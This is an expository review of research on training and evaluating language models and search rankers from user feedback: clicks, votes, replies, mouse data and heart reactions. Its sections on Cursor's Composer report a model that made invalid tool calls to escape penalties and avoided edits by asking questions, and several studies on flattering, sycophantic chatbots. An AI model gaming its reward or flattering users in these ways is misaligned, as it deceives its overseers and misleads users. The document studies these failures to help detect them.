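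A team can read follow-up messages as well as count them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the text of these messages helps a model improve a criticised answer. They extracted 1,000 complaints, corrections and similar replies from public collections of conversations. Two language models then revised each answer, once with the user's reply and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the reply and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

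To find out what kind of reply is most useful, the researchers planted errors in good answers. In one example, they removed a condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. They then simulated replies with different amounts of detail:

| What the reply contains | Larger model fixes the error | Smaller model fixes the error |
|---|---|---|
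| No reply | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row represents roughly the information a thumbs-down conveys. That information helps, but an explanation helps two to three times as much, and users often write one without being asked.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that using a stronger language model to compare the two versions, as many teams would, can hide the benefit of such revisions. They looked only at cases where the revision made with the reply had fixed the problem and the other had not. On the real conversations, the judge model preferred the successful revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In the rest, it chose the failed revision or declared a tie. Improvements in style seem to have influenced its choices, and it was less accurate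 on problems that a similar model couldn't fix without help.

These two percentages are less reliable than they look, because another language model decided which revisions fixed the problem. On a sample of the real conversations, its agreement with a human annotator (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the planted errors it was 0.81, so those results are more reliable. In those cases, the judge preferred the successful revision 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller. A team that uses a model judge to decide whether user replies are worth collecting may therefore discard good evidence, especially about mistakes that its best models also miss.

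Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used replies to train models without first labelling them as good or bad. Their example is a user who asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model the original request again, this time with the complaint attached, and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or piece of a word) of its first answer. The training signal for a token is

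log P(token, given the request and the reply) − log P(token, given the request alone)

Suppose the model had a 60% chance of putting a comma after "YES", and a 10% chance once it has seen the complaint. The signal for the comma is ln(0.1 / 0.6) = −1.8, so training makes the comma less likely. The signal for "YES" is near zero or positive because the complaint wasn't about that word, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

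The method also limits the harm from messages that aren't feedback. If a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second question hardly changes how the model would have written the email. The signals are therefore close to zero, and training on the exchange barely changes the model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 real conversations. One set came from a curated collection that keeps only the roughly 3% of conversations with signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. The other was a random sample of raw conversations. The scores below are percentages:

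| Benchmark | Before training | Curated conversations | Raw conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and some disappear on raw conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved by 8.2 points on general helpfulness but lost 1.2 points in maths and coding, even with curated data. The gains do seem to come from users' replies. When the researchers instead trained the smaller model to imitate the answers in the curated conversations, which older models had written, its helpfulness score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

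A user's reply can be clear feedback but unsuitable for training a model that serves other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A language model classified only 47.9% of their extracted feedback as something that should apply to all future users with the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method doesn't filter out feedback that is specific to one user. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, training discourages words like "Hey" in similar emails, although the next user may want a friendly one. The method also can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour.

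### Mouse movements and gaze

Users who write nothing still leave some evidence of what they read. Chang and colleagues built a dataset called IFLLM by having paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk question two chatbots side by side. They recorded the workers' mouse movements and used a webcam to track their gaze. After each pair of answers, the workers said which they preferred, so the researchers could check whether behaviour predicted the choice.

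Models given only the question and the answers predicted about 55% of 695 choices correctly, hardly better than guessing. With mouse and gaze records, accuracy rose to 64%. The most informative measurements included how long a worker spent on each answer and how far they read. The 64% is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers selected the 50 best measurements using all the data, including the choices they later tested on. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%.

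Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely without a separate reinforcement learning step. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers out of ten before and after this training:

| Source of the preferences | Choices predicted correctly | Gain in score |
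|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own stated choices | – | 0.11 |

The rise from 0.12 to 0.35 comes from mouse data alone. Adding gaze data improved the predictions slightly but roughly halved the gain from training, which the researchers attribute to noise in the webcam data. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.35 is unlikely to be chance. It is still small, at about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

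Surprisingly, predictions of the workers' choices were more useful than the choices themselves, perhaps partly because the researchers trained on the two differently. The predictions came with a confidence level, so training could concentrate on the clearest cases, while a stated choice counted the same whether the worker had a strong preference or none. The table therefore suggests that a team should record or estimate how confident users are in their votes. It is not good evidence that a company should ignore votes and track the mouse instead.

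The setting also made mouse data more informative. Long answers overflowed their boxes, so workers had to point at an answer to scroll through it. When answers were short, mouse and gaze were only weakly related. An ordinary chatbot shows one answer on a page that scrolls as a whole, and phones have no mouse. When the workers saw one answer at a time, the same kinds of measurements explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings.

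The sample was also small and unusual. Chang and colleagues kept 59 of 83 workers after quality checks, and 27 workers had completed 80% of the tasks. Everyone had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation, whereas an unpaid user can leave at any time. A company repeating the experiment on its own users would need their permission to record how they read.

### Five signals in Meta's social chatbots

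Meta has tried to learn from behaviour on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al.) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict five signals: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, attached a heart, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down, or wrote feedback. They kept only two, continuing and the thumbs-up, and decided against using either as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

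They had found four problems:

- Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but they do react to the final answer. A model trained to predict the thumb therefore prefers a long answer to a useful question.
- Thumbs-ups often come at the end of a conversation, when the character is saying thank you or good night. The predictor learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation.
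- A user's mood from earlier turns affects the reaction to the latest reply, so the predictor pays too much attention to what came before.

The third problem can make a useless predictor look accurate. Suppose 80% of reactions to role-play are positive and 80% of reactions to images are negative, and both activities are equally common. A predictor that uses only the activity is right 80% of the time, but it can't be used to pick the better of two role-play replies. To catch this, a team should test its predictor on answers to the same or similar requests.

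Meta used the two signals only to select training data. It generated several replies to a real user's message, ranked them with the predicted signals as extra scores, and trained the chat model on the best one. Using the signals as the reward in reinforcement learning would have risked reward hacking. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta could control which pairs they saw, for example by filtering out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emoji.

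Annotators' judgments are noisy too. In one experiment where three people judged each pair, training on their judgments raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed. When measured against the labels of a single randomly chosen annotator, accuracy stayed at about 59 to 60%. A team that tests its reward model against one person's opinion per pair, as happens with ordinary user votes, could easily miss a real improvement.

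The annotators did not prevent every failure either. Meta's reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on messages from real users, well above the usual 50 to 65%. On messages from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the number of people chatting regularly hardly changed, and the amount of chatting per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on an unreliable score, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

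Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how regularly people chatted and 19.4% in how much they chatted. Meta wanted these increases, but like the signals in the table, they can be interpreted in two ways. A character that takes six messages to get to the point can increase how much people chat without satisfying them.

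## Checking whether what users choose serves them

A team that asks users to vote between two answers learns only which one they liked when they read it, even if the team randomises the order, corrects for position bias and collects thousands of deliberate votes. A traveller may vote for the answer that says no visa is necessary and find out at the airport that the answer was wrong. Search engines had a milder version of this problem. Searchers choose a link before they have seen the page, but they usually find out soon after clicking whether it helps.

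### Attractive summaries in search results

A searcher decides whether to click from a title and a few lines of summary, so a click measures how relevant the searcher expects the page to be. Yue, Patel and Roehrig (2010), in *Beyond position bias*, tested whether attractive summaries raise that expectation. Search engines print the words of the query in bold, which makes some results more eye-catching than others. According to the blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), the researchers looked at how bold words in titles and summaries changed the share of people who clicked, and found substantial evidence of presentation bias on Google's search engine.

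Interleaving doesn't correct for users' tendency to click more on pages whose titles repeat the query. If ranker B tends to pick such pages, it gets the extra clicks wherever the coin toss puts those pages.

Appearance can also affect opinions of unrelated qualities. In *Summary Attributes and Perceived Search Quality*, Rose, Orr and Kantamneni (2007) asked groups of searchers to judge results from summaries in which editors had changed one attribute, such as length. Some changes made no difference, but others had a "halo effect" and also changed people's opinions of seemingly unrelated qualities.

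A chatbot user can read the whole answer before voting, which removes part of the problem. But the user still can't see whether the facts are true or what will happen if they follow the advice.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations let a voter check an answer, but only if the voter opens them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a section of Chatbot Arena where both anonymous models could search the web. They added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model to see which features were associated with winning. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often.

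For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check the citations. It split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the page it cited, and labelled the citation as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead in supporting citations on the study's normalised scale should win 57.1% of the time (coefficient 0.285). The same lead in irrelevant citations gives 56.8% (coefficient 0.273). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

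Many irrelevant citations would be hard to spot without careful reading. Some models cited a loosely related source, and others made a claim that differed slightly from the source they linked.

This evidence is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge. An answer that makes more claims tends to have more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked it because it was thorough. To test whether the citations themselves affect votes, a team could show some users an answer with its proper citations and others the same text with irrelevant ones.

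### Flattery in blind comparisons

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had 530 people talk to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had fine-tuned two of the models on ratings that a larger group, including these 530 people, had given two years earlier. A language model scored the replies for four traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement and unwarranted flattery, and relationship-seeking meant behaving like a friend rather than a tool. The table shows how a one-unit increase in each trait went with people's preferences, after adjusting for length and the other traits:

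| Trait | Odds of being ranked best | Rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +33% | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +18% | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +12% | +1.1 |
| Taking clear positions | +7% | no significant effect |

Participants rewarded specificity most, as one would hope, but sycophancy came second on both measures. Participants preferred the fine-tuned models, which scored half a point higher than the other two on a ten-point sycophancy scale.

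Kirk and colleagues didn't measure whether the flattery did any harm. Participants gave their ratings right after conversations that lasted a few minutes, and someone who enjoyed the praise may not have been harmed by it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested for harm in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

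The table shows how the people who received sycophantic replies differed from those who received critical ones:

| Measure | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying stated author | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

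When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

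In the third experiment, participants rated the sycophantic model 0.46 points higher on a seven-point quality scale, about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one participant from each group at random, the one who had talked to the sycophantic model would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. A team choosing between these two models by user ratings would therefore have released the sycophantic one. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was excessively flattering.

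The first two experiments give better evidence that flattery served people badly, because the forum's verdict provides a standard, though only one community's. In the third, nobody judged whether participants had been in the wrong. Some may have been right not to apologise, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, say they sought ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes.

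The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people often took a neutral reply as agreement. Criticism may therefore have caused part of the gap by making people more apologetic. The researchers measured intentions soon after the reply, so the results don't show whether any relationships suffered.

### Approval ratings in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for what they call disempowerment, where a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. A language model classified each conversation by its potential for these harms. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that colleagues are secretly following them, or write every message the user sends to a partner.

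Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, the most common of the three harms.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

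Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval was well below average in conversations where users had taken actions like these, and it was also low where they had adopted moral judgments that weren't their own. But where users had adopted false beliefs, approval was still above average.

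The low ratings are partly a product of the method. The researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The high ratings in cases involving false beliefs are more informative, because they suggest that people can act on a bad answer and still approve of it.

The study also doesn't show that users would have disliked a more careful reply, because each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody rated an alternative. Someone who asks "what should I do?" may like getting a direct answer. Anthropic's reward model, trained to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering replies overall on 360 invented prompts. The bias in raw user ratings therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to every reward model.

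### What users know that outside judges don't

Replacing users with experts would lose information because, as Miroyan and colleagues point out, only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they meant by it. Three experts reviewed 100 of their comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The experts weren't necessarily right when they disagreed with the user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants judged identical pairs twice, three days apart, and agreed with their own earlier choices at the same rate, so some of the disagreement between experts and users is probably ordinary inconsistency.

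Mittal and colleagues describe a developer who chose a code edit with more comments over one that handled errors more robustly, while a language model judge chose the more robust edit. The developer may well be right if the script will run only once or if colleagues have to understand it. Across the three kinds of coding help in the study, the majority choice of outside annotators matched the user's 12 to 23 percentage points more often than the best model judge's did, but still differed from it up to a third of the time.

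Some preferences that may look like prejudice to an outside judge also have good reasons. Voters in Search Arena were less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or unsuitable for questions about recent events. In one case, the user had asked about sports news, and the winning answer cited a news outlet with newer information.

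Correcting for style can remove something that users value. A team worried about long answers can add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds(A beats B) = s(A) − s(B) + β × (length of A − length of B)

In Search Arena, the length coefficient β was 0.334, with length on a normalised scale. If A's answers are one unit longer than B's and A wins 60% of the votes, A has a log-odds lead of 0.41. Subtracting 0.33 for length leaves about 0.07, which is a corrected win rate of 52%. This correction treats the whole effect of length as bias. If half of the effect came from useful content, such as an exception to a general rule, the corrected win rate should be 56%.

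PRISM-X has the same ambiguity. Adjusting for length greatly reduced the advantage of the model that Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, although the version adapted to each person kept a significant lead. A team can't tell from the votes alone how much of the lost advantage came from padding. It could measure the effect of padding by having a model lengthen an answer without adding information and letting users choose between the two versions.

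A team could also compare users' votes with their own considered views of how a model should behave. In 2023, participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues described in a few sentences how they wanted a model to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. If someone asks for honest criticism but keeps choosing flattery, the team can see that the votes conflict with that person's own standard, without an outsider having to decide what is good for them.

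### Asking again after the outcome is known

The most direct check is to ask users for a second rating once they know how things turned out. Someone who chose a cover letter can say a month later whether they would choose it again. Sharma and colleagues found that approval was low among people who regretted acting on the advice, which gives some reason to expect the second rating to differ from the first. But they compared different conversations, so this is weaker evidence than two ratings from the same person would be.

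This check fails for false beliefs like those in that study, because a user who still believes a false claim will approve of it again. Asking again helps only if the user has learned something in the meantime, so where possible the team should tell the user the outcome before asking. For example, it could tell a programmer that the code they chose failed two tests and then ask which version they would pick now.

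A delayed rating also needs a control group, because people change their minds even when they learn nothing new. Suppose 40% of users switch to the other answer after seeing the outcome, and 32% of a control group switch when asked again without seeing it. The outcome then accounts for only about 8 percentage points of the switching.

Collecting delayed ratings requires contacting many users. If 54% of one model's users are satisfied a month later and 50% of another's, a team needs about 2,500 ratings per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in ten replies, the team has to contact 25,000 users of each model. Those who reply may also have had unusually good or bad outcomes. Most teams could do this only occasionally, to learn which kinds of immediate approval tend to last.

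### Planting faults and verifying answers

A planted fault shows more quickly what voters notice. The team takes a good answer, makes a copy with one known error, and shows the two in random order. If a share d of users notice the error and reject that copy, while everyone else chooses at random, the good version wins

d + (1 − d) / 2 = (1 + d) / 2

of the votes. If it wins 60%, about 20% of users noticed the error. About 200 votes are enough to detect a 60–40 preference, so a team could test several kinds of error, such as a wrong date, an irrelevant citation or a missing safety warning.

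If users choose the good version less than half the time, the fault itself is attractive. The closest example is Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where some of the AI-generated replies endorsed behaviour the forum had condemned, and participants rated these replies more highly. Each participant saw only one reply, so a side-by-side choice might give a different result. Seeing both replies could make the flattery more obvious or the criticism look harsher.

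A company shouldn't plant a wrong drug dose in a real conversation. Paid testers can compare responses with planted errors instead, and the researchers can tell them about the errors afterwards. But testers may read more carefully than ordinary users, so their detection rate is probably higher than ordinary users' would be.

Some answers can be checked without planting anything. A team can run the code, solve the equation or look up the date, then keep the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. If users chose the correct answer in 280 of 400 such pairs, their votes were right 70% of the time. The team can examine the other 120 pairs to see what misled users, perhaps a longer explanation or a more confident tone. Miroyan and colleagues' citation analysis is a version of this check, although a language model verified the citations and will have made some mistakes.

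The researchers also ran a comparison in which votes did seem to depend on the substance of the answers. Visitors to the site's ordinary chat section compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, and the researchers hid the search version's citations. Voters still preferred that version for questions that asked for a fact (p = 0.012), which the presence of links can't explain.

Only some of the questions people ask have answers that can be checked. Nobody can look up whether a user should forgive a friend, and sycophancy is hardest to detect in this kind of conversation. A team that finds its users' votes reliable on code and facts can't assume they are also reliable on advice.

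### Reporting results by type of request

Gemini's overall result doesn't show the advantage on factual questions, partly because voters leaned the other way on requests to process a text (p = 0.077). Of 544 comparisons, the version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and 245 were ties.

Splitting the results by type of request also creates false alarms. With eight types and no real differences, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% threshold. Adjusting for eight tests lowers the threshold to about 0.006, which the result for factual questions does not meet. That result has some support from the site's search section, where a model without search did clearly worse on such questions (p = 0.00006), although citations were visible there and the model faced different opponents. A team should choose its categories before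 looking at the votes and repeat any surprising result on new data.

A feature can also matter more for one type of request than another. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.156 on factual questions, less than half its value for all requests. In Mittal and colleagues' coding chats, people preferred shorter explanations, while language model judges preferred longer ones. A single length correction would be too strong for the factual questions and in the wrong direction for the coding explanations.

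Reporting by type matters most where harm is concentrated in a small part of the traffic. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average approval rating therefore mostly reflects requests where this risk is low. Suppose relationship advice is 5% of a product's traffic and a more flattering model raises approval there by 10 points. The overall rating rises by half a point, which looks like a small, harmless improvement unless someone breaks the rating down by type.

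## Training a model on its own users' feedback

Search engines use clicks to train rankers as well as to compare them. The trained ranker then determines which results users see, and therefore which clicks the engine collects next. Training a language model on its users' feedback creates the same loop, and the model also adapts to whatever rule turns that feedback into a score.

### The feedback loop in search

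Suppose page P comes first and page Q fifth on 1,000 results pages, and users click P 300 times and Q 100 times. If everyone sees the first result but only one user in five looks as far as the fifth, then about 200 people saw Q and half of them clicked it, compared with 30% for P. Q is then probably the better page, but a ranker trained on the click counts keeps P on top, where it goes on collecting more clicks.

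Collecting more clicks doesn't fix position bias. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) trained rankers on simulated clicks and found that extra data brought almost no improvement without a correction for position.

One remedy is to vary the ranking at random. FairPairs does this by swapping neighbouring results, and the idea of partly random rankings goes back at least to *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* in 2005. *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011) used a random exploration bucket, a share of traffic set aside for collecting clicks free of position bias. But some users get worse results while the engine collects its data.

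The other remedy keeps the ranking as it is and divides each click by the chance that the user saw the result. P's 300 clicks count as 300 / 1 = 300, while Q's 100 count as 100 / 0.2 = 500, so the ranker learns to put Q higher.

The engineers first need to know how likely users are to look at each position. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel estimated this on a search engine for scientific articles by swapping the top result with one from a random position, down to the 21st, for seven days. If users click the same results 30% of the time in first place and 6% of the time in fifth, for example, they look at the fifth position about a fifth as often. The lowest estimate was about 12% of the rate for first place. The researchers then trained a ranker on 21 days of ordinary clicks, weighted using these estimates, and tested it by interleaving. The new ranker won 87 queries and lost 48 against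 the engine's hand-tuned ranker, and won 95 and lost 60 against a ranker trained on unweighted clicks.

Weighting becomes unreliable when users have only a small chance of seeing a result. Suppose a result appears on 1,000 pages, but only ten people see it and five click it. Each click has a weight of 100, for a total of 500, and two clicks more or fewer would change the total to 700 or 300. Engineers can limit this noise by raising every chance below some threshold, such as 0.1, to the threshold, but that undervalues results far down the page. Weighting also can't correct for results that nobody saw.

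The evidence from large search engines is less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, 2024) found that these corrections reliably improved click predictions on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, but did not reliably improve rankings as judged by experts. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) reports that the published gains disappear when the ranker that collected the clicks was already good. A good ranker puts relevant results at the top, which makes it harder to tell how many of their clicks come from position alone.

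*To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) compared the two remedies in simulations. Weighting gave the best rankings when clicks had little noise and bias. When simulated users clicked almost at random, weighting produced a ranker worse than the original, even after a million searches. Deploying the retrained ranker every 200,000 searches made the rankings worse still, because each bad ranker's results were then used to collect the training data for the next. A method that varied the rankings at random and learned after every search gave users worse results at first, but overtook the original ranker within 21,000 searches, even with these noisy clicks.

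### Why weighting is harder for long texts

A company that has votes on an old model's answers can try the same correction when it trains a new model. It weights each vote by

weight = P(answer, new model) / P(answer, old model)

so that an answer counts double if the new model is twice as likely to write it. The company needs no swap experiment, because the old model's own calculations supply its probabilities. But the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the weight is a product too, with one ratio per token. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, point out that its variance grows exponentially with length.

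The effective sample size measures the damage. For N answers with weights w, the share of the data that remains useful is

(sum of w)² / (N × sum of w²)

As *PipelineRL* (2025) notes, this share is exactly 1 when the answers come from the model in training. Suppose instead that the new model gives each token a probability typically about 10% higher or lower than the old one did. If these changes are independent, the share falls roughly as follows:

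| Length of the text | Useful share of the data |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens (a short code completion) | 90% |
| 100 tokens (a paragraph) | 37% |
| 500 tokens (a long answer) | 0.7% |

The company would learn about as much from 10,000 votes on long answers as from 67 fresh ones. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that weights for long agent sessions can span several orders of magnitude, so a few samples dominate the average.

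A common compromise weights each token separately. This reduces the noise but, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, introduces a bias because it ignores whether the new model would have written the text before that token. Shen and colleagues instead shrink extreme weights smoothly. Their training on maths and code stayed stable even when they used one batch of answers for 64 successive updates. That is useful within a training run, but votes on a model from six months ago are much further out of date. A vote on an old answer also gives no information about an answer that only the new model would write.

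The alternative is to deploy the new model and collect on-policy data, meaning feedback on the outputs of the version in training. The short-video app Kuaishou tested this with a recommender that generates a three-token code for each video. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training on feedback about an older system's recommendations reduced video views by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%. When the training data included feedback on the new recommender's own choices, with about the same total number of examples, views rose by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. The team couldn't calculate the older system's probabilities and treated every probability ratio as 1, so some of the difference may come from the missing weights.

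### Cursor Tab and its acceptance rate

Cursor trains its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, on live feedback. The method, called a policy gradient, makes suggestions with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely:

change in the model ∝ average of [reward × gradient of log P(suggestion)]

The average has to cover the current model's suggestions, so each update leaves the existing data slightly out of date. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

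They illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's rule also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible further edits elsewhere in the code.

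The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790, of which users would accept about 303 and reject about 487, down from 700. The improvement is mostly a reduction in unwanted interruptions, which is still worth having.

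A team that looked only at the acceptance rate could end up with a much less useful model. A model that suggested only closing brackets might have 90 of 100 suggestions accepted. That 90% rate would be higher than the new Tab model's 38% in this example, although the bracket model would help less than a third as often. Cursor's simple reward gives the bracket model a total of 65 points and the new Tab model 106, because each accepted suggestion adds to the total. Like the votes in Copilot Arena, the reward doesn't measure whether the accepted code works or lasts.

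### How Composer adapted to its reward

An interleaving test normally compares two fixed rankers, so ignoring queries without clicks doesn't change how either ranker behaves. A model in training does change in response to the scoring rule, including the rule for which examples to leave out.

Cursor encountered this problem with Composer, its coding agent. Composer edits code by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

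Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. The probabilities of all outputs must add up to one, so other outputs become more likely, including broken calls, which receive no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Much of the data cleaning that is harmless when comparing fixed systems carries the same risk. A team might drop conversations that end in an error, answers that take too long or sessions without a reply. Before training on the rest, it should check whether the model can cause data to be dropped.

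Another failure came from a reward based partly on Composer's edits. The model wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some clarifying questions are useful, but this reward always favoured another question over a risky edit. If the reward hadn't been changed, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

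Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours in 2026. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests for regressions before release. Those tests matter because, as in Jagerman and colleagues' simulations, a bad version would otherwise collect the data for its successor. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the trained model had these effects:

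- Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%.
- Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.
- Waiting time fell by 10.3%.

These are better measures than acceptance, because a user who keeps an edit has had some time to find its faults. However, Cursor gives no margins of error. A model trained on users' responses should do well on measures of those responses, so independent checks, such as whether the edited code later needed a bug fix, would be more convincing.

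The five-hour cycle also depends on quick feedback. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an agent works on a task for a whole day, its model will be about five releases out of date by the time the user sees the result. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

### Meta's heart reactions

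Meta has published the most detailed account of training a chatbot on explicit feedback from its users. Han and colleagues used the hearts that users give to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, a method they call reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF).

The researchers chose hearts partly because of a link to retention. They checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot that day. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

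This link is too weak to show that more hearts would keep more users. People who already like a chatbot probably both give more hearts and return more often. Even if hearts did cause people to return, 10 percentage points is an enormous change for such a rare reaction. Meta's largest gain, 28%, is a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, which at the same rate would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

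Han and colleagues used the model that predicted hearts to score ten earlier chat models on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live A/B tests. None of these chat models had trained directly for hearts, though, so the result doesn't show whether the predictor stays accurate when a model is trained to maximise its scores.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All of them used a reward for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts varied:

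| Weight on hearts | Change in live hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

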